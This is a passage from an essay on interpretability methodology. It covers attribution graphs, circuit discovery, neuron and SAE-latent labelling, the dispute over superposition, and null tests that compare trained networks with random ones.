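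The error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace where their contribution came from. Ameisen and colleagues call the missing computation "dark matter" and attribute it partly to dictionaries too small to hold every concept the model might represent. They say the circuits they describe are only partial. In one case, they gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph did not show what had led to the refusal.

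Researchers can't simply delete the errors. Shi and colleagues report that when Samuel Marks and colleagues removed similar error terms from circuits made of SAE latents, the model's performance broke down, which means the readable latents had been relying on the unreadable error terms.

Holding the attention patterns fixed hides other steps. In one example, Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C). The graph traced its answer, B, to a latent that was active on the correct option, but did not show how the model had recognised that 1945 was correct, because that step depended on attention.

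A transcoder may also predict the right values by a different mechanism from the model's. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph built from ordinary transcoders had a chain of seven steps, which the cross-layer version collapsed into latents at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is wrong about the mechanism if the model computes in stages. When the researchers disturbed a latent, the effects in the local replacement model and the real model were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but became less similar in later layers. The researchers rightly treat the graphs as hypotheses to test with experiments on the real model.

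### Circuit discovery

In circuit discovery, researchers look for the parts of the model that matter for one task. They choose a set of prompts, a list of parts to test and a number that measures success. They then patch or ablate each part in turn and keep those that change the measure enough. The surviving parts and connections are the circuit. For example, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and their measure was the difference between the model's scores for the two names.

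*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists what must be true for patching to reveal the mechanism. The circuit must include every route by which the model produces the answer. The patch must not open a route the model does not normally use. The measure must also capture the behaviour the researcher cares about, which a difference between the model's scores for two names might not.

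The choice of units also affects how large a circuit appears. In a 70-million-parameter model, Marks and colleagues could account for most of the performance on subject-verb agreement with about 100 SAE latents, but needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Neither number is simply "the size of the circuit", since each depends on the units used. The circuits they interpreted were smaller and preserved only about a fifth of the behaviour.

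At best, the method shows that changing these parts changes the behaviour on these prompts. Joshi and colleagues point out that several different circuits may pass the same test, and that which one a researcher finds can depend on the settings. Until somebody has looked for other circuits, it is therefore safer to call the result "a circuit" than "the circuit".

### Written descriptions

Labels depend on the texts that the labeller inspects. In the classic demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the language model BERT 624,712 sentences from four datasets. For a given neuron in the last layer, they looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that activated it most strongly. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event.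 The top sentences from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

Two annotators then read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 neurons, 82% of the sets for 33 random directions in activation space, and 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. By Bayes' rule, finding a pattern multiplies the odds that a set came from a neuron rather than a random direction by 0.80/0.82, or about 0.98, so it is almost no evidence either way. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the datasets.

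Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the furthest sentences in almost any direction will resemble each other. The four datasets also occupy different regions, so the furthest sentences in one dataset need not resemble those in another. They also suspect that the annotators made some errors.

Researchers have since changed how they choose examples. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that predict a specific next token, and checks that each neuron's top examples come from at least two datasets in a large mixed collection. Ameisen and colleagues use several datasets, include texts that activate a latent only moderately or weakly, and look at which output tokens the latent promotes.

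The researchers still mislabelled some latents. For addition, they could check their labels against all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They had labelled one latent "the sum ends in 5" because a 5 usually came next in the texts they read, but it was active only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Testing it on 7 + 8 would have exposed the error, because that sum also ends in 5 and the latent would have been inactive. Few topics are as easy to check as addition. For a latent labelled as refusing requests, for example, there is no complete list of ways to refuse to test against.

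Language models now write many of the labels, and researchers score each label by how well it predicts the latent's activity on new texts. This improves on a reader's impression of ten sentences because the prediction can fail. But Joshi and colleagues note that a high score is evidence of when the latent is active, not of what it does in the model, and that even random structure can score well. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) objects that researchers who rely on an explainer model have added a second black box.

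Some newer methods skip the example texts. The survey by Barez and colleagues covers Patchscopes, which uses a language model to explain its own internal representations, and LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to describe activations in words. The researcher supplies an activation and a question and gets back an answer in English. The answer is informative only if it depends on the activation. A language model can write a plausible answer from the question alone, so a researcher should insert an activation from an unrelated text and check that the answer changes.

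### How often papers state their assumptions

In May 2026, Lin and Liu audited ten papers chosen to cover circuit discovery and patching, SAEs, probing and causal abstraction (matching a network to a simpler causal model). They looked for identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would support a paper's causal claim over its rivals. No paper had a section for these assumptions. Six discussed some, and the other four stated none. Five papers offered a performance measure, such as how well a circuit reproduces a behaviour, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Three more offered such a measure as support but added caveats.

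One person coded the ten papers, which were not a random sample, so we cannot use these numbers to estimate how common the problem is. A follow-up with two coders and thirty papers also found no dedicated section in any paper. But these coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would probably have found none even if every paper had one, and the result therefore fails the working test. They also agreed only slightly better than chance about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

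Joshi and colleagues asked in February 2026 whether papers are worded more strongly than their methods support. They used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of claim. The lowest level covers claims that two things are associated, the second covers claims that changing one changes the other, and the third covers claims about what would have happened in a particular case under a different condition. Joshi and colleagues also placed claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique at the third level. They compared the level implied by each claim's wording with the level its method could support. For example, ablation can support a second-level claim, but "this is the circuit" suggests a third-level one.

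The language model Claude Opus 4.5 was the main annotator for 186 claims from 50 papers. People wrote the definitions and arranged for 43 claims to be checked against the original papers, and 84% of those claims needed no correction. Of the claims that could be scored, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method supported. That falls to 47% without the cases that rest only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit".

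The figure depends heavily on the annotator. When seven language models classified the same claims with the same instructions, the rate ranged from 34% to 66%, and Opus 4.5 itself gave 42%. The figure also depends on how one reads certain verbs. The coding rules put "encodes" at the third level, but the checklist at the end of the paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of the first. Joshi and colleagues say the figure measures how far the wording could mislead a reader, and they warn against treating it as a measure of unreliable findings.

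Neither audit gives a trustworthy rate, but a reader should expect to work out many of a paper's assumptions for themselves.

### Questions to put to any tool

1. Which model, layer, texts, labels and settings did the researcher choose, and did they try others?
2. How must the model's features be arranged for the tool to find them?
3. Which properties always, or nearly always, occurred together in the data?
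4. How much did the tool fail to reconstruct, and does the model's behaviour depend on that part?
5. What did the researcher hold fixed or leave out?
6. Who or what wrote the labels, and on which texts could those labels have failed?
7. Is the claim that information is present, that changing something has an effect, or that this is the only mechanism, and which of these does the evidence support?
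8. What would the tool have produced if the claim were false?

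## Neurons or learned features: a dispute over what to observe

Early interpretability researchers studied networks one neuron at a time, and some neurons could not be simply labeled. The most famous, in an image-recognition network, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

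Superposition became the leading explanation for these polysemantic neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data and found that the networks represented features in overlapping ways when they had fewer neurons than features. The researchers warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

A year later Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding" and used SAEs to break a model's activations into more features than it had neurons. Much of the field did the same, and the theory then determined which numbers researchers recorded. A researcher who expects neurons to be unreadable, and so examines only SAE latents, will not find a readable neuron.

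### Circuits made of neurons

By 2025, researchers who traced circuits rarely included neurons even as a comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, first released in November 2025. They point out that earlier comparisons with SAEs had usually measured the MLP's output values instead of the neurons inside it. Because the MLP applies its activation function to each neuron separately, there is some reason to expect a single neuron to have its own role, but no similar reason to expect this of a single output value.

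They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which "have" should score higher than "has". The benchmark came from Samuel Marks and colleagues, who had needed far more neurons than SAE latents to account for the behaviour. Arora and colleagues ranked the units by their estimated effect, kept the top ones as the circuit, and set all the others to their average values. They then calculated

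$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verbs in the intact model (M), with only the circuit working (C), and with every unit set to its average (∅). If these gaps were 5, 4.6 and 1, faithfulness would be 3.6/4, or 0.9. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, which should destroy the behaviour if the circuit is complete.

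Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, though still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE latents. The remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues replaced the usual method for estimating each unit's effect, which was noisy in deep models, with one called RelP. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Both tests used the original model, so a badly chosen circuit would have scored badly.

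This removes one reason for preferring latents, at least for agreement in sentences built from templates. Results from two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion. These results don't show that the 200 neurons are readable, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably thorough circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The car and the dogs

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the early evidence, but in October 2026 he withdrew his interpretation of it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the classic cases because their tools were weak and their networks had design faults.

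In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other in print. A 2023 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, had already distinguished superposition from composition, in which several neurons, each with its own meaning, jointly describe a thing. Cammarata now attributes the car circuit to composition and ordinary generalisation.

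He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but in the new version 99–100% were easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were occurring, single neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things, but they responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car.

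This is the best experiment in the essay because it changes the suspected cause and holds everything else fixed. Its weak point is the judgement that a neuron is "easy to interpret". Annotators studying BERT found patterns along random directions as often as in neurons, so a high rating is weak evidence unless random directions in the same network are rated much lower.

For language models the change in the numbers is just as large. In 2023 the median neuron in Anthropic's small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues now estimate that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (The neurons in most current models can take large negative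 values as well as large positive ones, and the audit counts each side, or pole, separately.)

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining untidiness comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A reader who saw only the finished neuron might call these unrelated. But a plausible chain of small steps is poor evidence by itself, because such a chain can connect almost any two topics. A record of the neuron during training is better evidence, and Cammarata says the pattern holds wherever he has looked.

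He warns against taking the 90% too seriously, since it depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. In smaller samples, counting only strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

### Goodfire's measurements

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study published in November and co-authored by Cammarata, relies less on impressions. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. On every run they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

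They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later neurons used its output, and grouped each neuron's activity into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A few had more, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the ablation damage that the best possible simulation could have repaired. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text.

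The 95% score is the least impressive of these results. A description that joined two unrelated topics with "or" could score just as well, and random text is easy to rule out. The simulation is a harder test, because a vague description would not be enough to predict how strongly the neuron should fire at each token.

An average can also hide large increases in loss on a small share of tokens. If the loss doubled on 2.9% of tokens and stayed the same on the rest, the average would rise by about 2.9%, provided those tokens were otherwise typical. Superposition is supposed to store rare features, so its defenders would look for this kind of damage.

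### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

The newer studies pay more attention to a neuron's effects than the older ones did. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons (leaving out constants):

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on input x, and wᵢ is the neuron's output vector, a fixed list of numbers. The early researchers collected the inputs that made aᵢ(x) large and checked whether those inputs had anything in common. One can also ask how adding wᵢ affects the rest of the computation.

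*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats explaining what activates a neuron and explaining what the neuron does to the output as separate problems, because they concern different functions. The first function maps a text to the neuron's activation, and the second maps that activation to the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) cites earlier work in which descriptions that scored well on inputs tended to score badly on an intervention, and it gets better descriptions by combining information about inputs and outputs.

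Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge neurons mainly by their effect on output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases it makes "John" more likely. Judged by its inputs alone, it looks like another cat-and-car neuron, and an automatic description of when it fires does not mention John. Cammarata describes a similar case, a neuron for the Titanic. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but a tool that looked only at the preceding text reported that it had unrelated functions.

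Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not directly refute the older reports, which looked at the variety of texts that activate a neuron. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so its contribution can change only in size and sign from one text to the next, however varied the texts. For example, if the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean always made a quotation mark more likely, it would be highly polysemantic by the older measure but not by Shone and Dunlap's.

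The 1% does count against a stronger form of superposition. If a network packed unrelated features into the same neurons for lack of room, many output vectors should be mixtures that make unrelated words, such as "John" and "volcano", more likely. Shone and Dunlap rarely found such mixtures, and their result could have come out differently.

However, it could have done so only to the extent that their instrument could detect a mixture. They read output vectors through the J-lens (Jacobian lens), a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to give each layer one fixed conversion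 from activations to words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average, and offer an improved lens that mostly discards those values.

The lens's omissions are more worrying. Its makers, in a passage Viswanath quotes, estimate that it accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. Viswanath examined the remainder in a Llama model and found that it affected behaviour too. If a neuron adds "John" together with a signal that the model never puts into words, the lens will show only "John", and the neuron will count as having one concept. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, which gives some protection against a misleading lens. Even so, the 1% figure covers only concepts the J-lens can read.

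### Strong and weak activations

Much of the conflict disappears once both camps use the same definition of "what a neuron does". Both can accept that the John neuron fires on two unrelated questions and adds "John" in both cases. They still disagree about two factual questions: whether the model uses a neuron's weak and miscellaneous activations, and whether it has features that no single neuron represents.

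Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report mixed evidence on this dispute in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They compared neurons with 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many transcoder latents were copies of neurons, with input and output directions that both matched a single neuron's at a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Two random directions in a space of 2,500 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these matches are not due to chance. In late layers, the copies accounted for about half of all latent activity, and for 58% to 83% in the Gemma 3 family. There were very few copies in early layers.

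A transcoder is trained to imitate the MLP, so it will naturally copy some of the MLP's neurons. But if the model's real features were spread over many neurons, the most efficient sparse imitation should have used directions other than those of single neurons. In late layers, the transcoder mostly copied single neurons instead.

They also checked how easy it was to recognise what activates each unit. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when judged on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations. So the reports of polysemantic neurons were not simply errors, and part of the dispute is about whether to examine weaker activations as well as the strongest.

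Anthropic researchers had earlier designed an activation function, SoLU, to discourage superposition. It made many more neurons readable, but the model performed worse until they added a rescaling step. They came to suspect, according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, that this step "may allow superposition to be smuggled through in smaller activations". The neuron camp's best results come from the strongest few per cent of each neuron's activations, so they do not rule out superposition in the weaker ones.

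To look for features that no single neuron represents, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder latent was really active on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. In a newer mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the figure for the best neuron was 20.1%. Superposition is supposed to be useful for features like these phrases, which are rare individually but common as a class. It is less clear whether the model itself treats each phrase as a unit. With a small trained correction, the most active neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although they reproduced the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder captures therefore makes little difference to the model's predictions.

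In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests that superposition occurs in the residual stream and not in the neurons. One reason is that computing with overlapping features everywhere would create too much interference. Another is that the stream needs compression more than the neurons do. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, and their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. If Linsefors is right, a researcher who studies neurons avoids superposition when recording activations but still has to deal with it when interpreting output vectors.

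### More neurons, and other texts

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted by the group inneratom-ai in late November 2026, repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Across the Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose.

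| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out an expert that is always active. With that expert counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together.

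This suggests that a whole network could be hard to understand even if each of its neurons were easy to understand, because 286,000 clear labels for one token are still far too many to read. Arora and colleagues needed 200 neurons for a single choice between two verbs. The objection doesn't show that any particular neuron is unreadable. To use it as an argument for latents, we would also need to know how many latents the same models need for the same loss.

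The group also found that neurons in an expert looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent to that expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. The group has not yet repeated this test on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

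testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks what texts Goodfire used. Interpretability is supposed to warn of behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and a description that works on ordinary documents may fail on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, or patterns that the model must learn within the prompt. The post also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. The neurons of BERT that seemed to mean different things in different datasets are a good reason to take this seriously, though so far the post is a request for experiments and reports no failures.

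### A new paradigm or better instruments

Parts of this story fit Kuhn well. Olah and Cammarata recorded the car circuit correctly in 2019 and saw it as an instance of superposition, much as astronomers recorded Uranus and saw it as a star. Researchers stopped including neurons in comparisons because they believed they already knew the result. The meaning of "what a neuron does" has also shifted. Tigges and colleagues say they now treat a neuron's computational role as primary and the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

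The old view also persists in works that took no part in the dispute. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (March 2026) treats it as settled that single neurons can very rarely be interpreted, and bases a philosophical argument on this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) calls polysemanticity "a pervasive challenge in state-of-the-art models". The old view's persistence is weak evidence for a revolution, since textbooks also lag behind ordinary corrections.

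There is a stronger case for calling this an ordinary correction than a Kuhnian revolution. Rivals in a Kuhnian revolution have trouble agreeing on what would count as a good result, but here both sides use the same tests. Arora and colleagues used a benchmark that SAE researchers had designed, and Shabalin and Piotrowski scored neurons and transcoders on the same measures. Several of the changes are plainly repairs to instruments, such as measuring the neurons instead of the MLP's output. Cammarata describes the study of neurons as "rapid normal science", using Kuhn's term for routine work within an accepted framework.

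Another possible explanation is that the networks themselves changed, which Kuhn's astronomers never had to consider about the objects they observed. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer kinds of MLP may favour sparse activity, and mixture-of-experts models enforce it. The one-layer model of 2023 may really have had messier neurons than Qwen3. Running the new tools on the old language models would help show whether the difference comes from better tools or tidier networks, as Cammarata's retraining of InceptionV1 did for image models.

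### Results that would decide between the camps

The two camps predict different results for a neuron that fires strongly on one topic and weakly on an unrelated one. If superposition is at work, the weak activations carry information that later layers recover by combining several neurons. Ablating those activations in all the neurons involved, only on texts about the second topic, should then damage the model's predictions about that topic in particular. If the neuron camp is right, the ablation should have little effect, or the neurons should prove to do the same job on both topics. A single well-documented circuit of this sort in a current language model, in which later neurons recover the hidden feature, would supply the kind of evidence that the car and dog example once seemed to provide.

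A prediction contest would be more useful in practice. Each side would get the same number of units and the same length of description, and would predict how ablating each unit changes the model's output on new texts. A third party should choose those texts in advance and include rare phrases, jailbreaks and patterns learned within the prompt. If neurons did as well as latents on all of these, there would be little reason to train a second network to interpret the first. If latents did better on rare phrases and weak activations, as Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest they might, researchers would still need them for those cases, even in models whose strongest neurons are easy to interpret.

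## Testing a tool on networks where the answer is known

Comparing predictions based on neurons with predictions based on latents could show that one set is better, but both might still rely on structure that the model does not have. Researchers can check for this by running a tool on a network whose structure they already know.

Chemists check their tests in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts observing a berry on the vine with experimenting on it by extracting its juice and adding reagents to test for copper compounds. If a chemist crushes the berry in a copper bowl, the test will come out positive whether or not the berry contains copper. To catch this error, chemists run the same test on a "blank" of pure water from the same bowl. To check that the test can detect copper at all, they also run it on a "spiked" sample, to which they have added a known amount.

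In interpretability, a network with random weights can serve as the blank. The spiked sample is a model with a planted behaviour, a behaviour or goal that researchers deliberately trained into it.

### Artefacts

The positive result from the copper bowl is an artefact because the chemist wrongly attributed the copper to the berry. The reagents worked, and the juice did contain copper. A chemist who knew about the bowl could subtract its contribution, so the contamination would be inconvenient but would not produce an artefact.

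Whether a result is an artefact therefore depends on what someone concludes from it. The SAE latent that merged trees with sidewalks may well be an artefact if a researcher reports it as one of the model's concepts, but it is still good evidence about which things occur together in the training texts.

Artefacts also differ from noise because repetition does not remove them. If the bowl itself causes a positive result, ten berries crushed in it will give ten positive results. Hanson's two biologists could not agree whether a mark in a cell was an organ or a clot of stain. They would have learned little from staining more cells of the same kind. They needed to use the same stain on a cell they knew had no such organ, prepared in the same way.

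Chadwick ran a blank test in Pettersson's laboratory by secretly stopping the particles from reaching the screen, and the assistants went on reporting flashes. He changed nothing else, so the assistants still believed there were particles to count. An interpretability researcher who knows that a network is random will probably label its latents less generously than usual. Somebody else should therefore mix these latents with latents from the trained network before the labelling begins.

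### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal was related to the photographs.

This happened because brain scans divide the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the analysis runs a separate statistical test on each one. If every test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 500 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a cube would count only if the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance was below 0.000005.

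*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and found activity at several layers that correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. They had deliberately repeated the salmon study's error by not correcting for multiple comparisons, and they did not expect the correlations to survive the correction.

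A probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than guessing. No correction will remove this result, because the probe really can predict sentiment, using information from the sentences that the network only passes along. A random network still turns each word into its own list of numbers, and the average over a sentence preserves some trace of which words were in it. A probe can learn that the numbers for "wonderful" go with good reviews and the numbers for "dreadful" with bad ones.

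Researchers have obtained similar results with other tools. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and some kinds of map still looked plausible. Those maps mostly highlighted edges, and a bird's outline looks like a sensible explanation of the answer "bird" whatever the network has learned. Other kinds changed as they should have, so the experiment was a reason to drop particular methods, not the whole approach.

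In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Across model sizes, the latents received automatic labelling scores similar to those of latents from trained transformers. The SAEs may have correctly found structure that comes from the text itself, some of which a random network preserves. If so, a good labelling score is not evidence that the model *learned* the feature. This explanation is more plausible for a latent that responds to one word, which is easy to get from a random network, than for a latent for irony, which would be much harder to explain without training.

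Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers match parts of the network to variables in the algorithm, replace the values of both with those from another input, and measure how often the network and the algorithm then give the same output. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching may be arbitrarily complicated. They obtained 100% agreement from randomly initialised language models on the sentences about Mary and John, a task those models could not do. They concluded that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information, such as that they encode it as directions, for a match to be informative.

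*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- Estimation error. The result varies with the random seed, the sample of texts or the settings, or the researchers ran many tests without correcting for it.
- Misspecification. Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when someone looks for a single direction for the days of the week and the model arranges them in a circle.
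- Non-identifiability. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measure and claim. For example, a researcher reports that a probe can read a property as evidence that the network computes it.

The random BERT experiment combines estimation error with the mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and comparison with random networks deals with much of the mismatch. The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest of the four problems. Comparison with random networks helps less with it, because two incompatible circuits can both do better than every random network.

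### The null test, step by step

In an earlier example, a probe for blue classified 94% of new sentences correctly, and guessing would have given 50%. To claim that the model *learned* to represent blue, the researcher also needs a null model, a comparison network built to lack the structure under study. The comparison is needed because even a random network may carry a good deal of information about blue, since it carries information about the words.

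1. Choose a statistic that measures success, before looking at any results. Here it is the probe's accuracy on new sentences.
2. Build B null networks. The researcher might make 99 copies of the model, each with freshly drawn random weights.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each copy, including training a new probe, and record the statistic.
4. Count the null networks whose statistic is at least as high as the real one, and calculate

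$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of nulls at least as extreme}}{B + 1}$$

If 2 of the 99 random networks reach 94% or more, p is 3/100, or 0.03.

If training had made no difference, the real network would be one more draw from the same source as the other 99. It would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would have a 3% chance of coming in the top three. The 1 added to the count represents the real network and keeps p above zero. The calculation is valid for any B, but a small B limits how low p can go. With 20 nulls, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

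The researcher should also report the size of the difference. If the random networks scored 90% on average and the trained model scored 94%, training added 4 percentage points. Comparing 94% with 50% would make the gain look eleven times as large, at 44 points.

A researcher can still make the mistake that the dead salmon study illustrated, which is to run many tests without correcting for them. BERT has 12 layers, so a researcher who tests every layer and reports the best one has run 12 tests. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. With 99 null networks, the lowest possible p is 0.01, so reaching the threshold would take at least 239. A solution that takes less compute is to use the best score across the 12 layers as the statistic, both for BERT and for every null network.

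### Beating chance and beating a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than the random networks, though the later layers came closer. On parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

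The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, and so do the random networks, because one can often tell a word's part of speech from the word alone. The comparison measures what the trained layers add to what the word alone reveals.

The third task came from a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who had found that a probe could read the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations. The new test used Pythia-160m, a small language model. Its null networks kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that the model first assigns to tokens) and randomised only the layers. The probe could predict about 45% of the variation in coordinates from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after they had passed through random layers. It did slightly better with the trained layers than with the random ones, and by the end of the model the difference was about 25 times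 the typical variation among the null networks. So training did add some geographic information to the layers, but much of the map was already in the embeddings. A modest difference can be highly statistically significant because null networks often vary very little.

Each kind of null network excludes a different explanation of the result:

| Null | What it keeps | What a better score rules out |
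|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and the texts | Chance, or a fault in the scoring |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the texts | That texts and architecture alone would produce the result |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the model learned about separate tokens | That the embeddings already contained it |
| One random layer | Everything learned elsewhere | That this layer's training made no difference |
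| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | That arbitrary directions would do as well as neurons |
| An earlier stage of training | What the model had learned by then | That the later training made no difference |

The null has to suit the claim being tested. Rotating the activations is useless for testing most linear probes, because a weighted sum can recover the same information after the rotation as before. But rotation is the right null for the claim that neurons are special. The BERT annotators in effect ran this test, and it did not support the claim, because they found as many patterns along random directions as along neurons.

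Most of these nulls are cheap, since shuffling labels or rotating activations requires no new training of the model. SAEs are more expensive, because the researcher must train a new one on every random network. There is less excuse for leaving the test out altogether. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, list this omission among the field's common pitfalls and recommend checking that a method's results get worse on such baselines. (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, and someone who is only browsing latents for ideas does not need a p-value.)

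This test is easy to pass, however, because a random network lacks everything that training provides. A tool could distinguish a random network from a trained one and still mislabel every latent.

### A blank that was not blank

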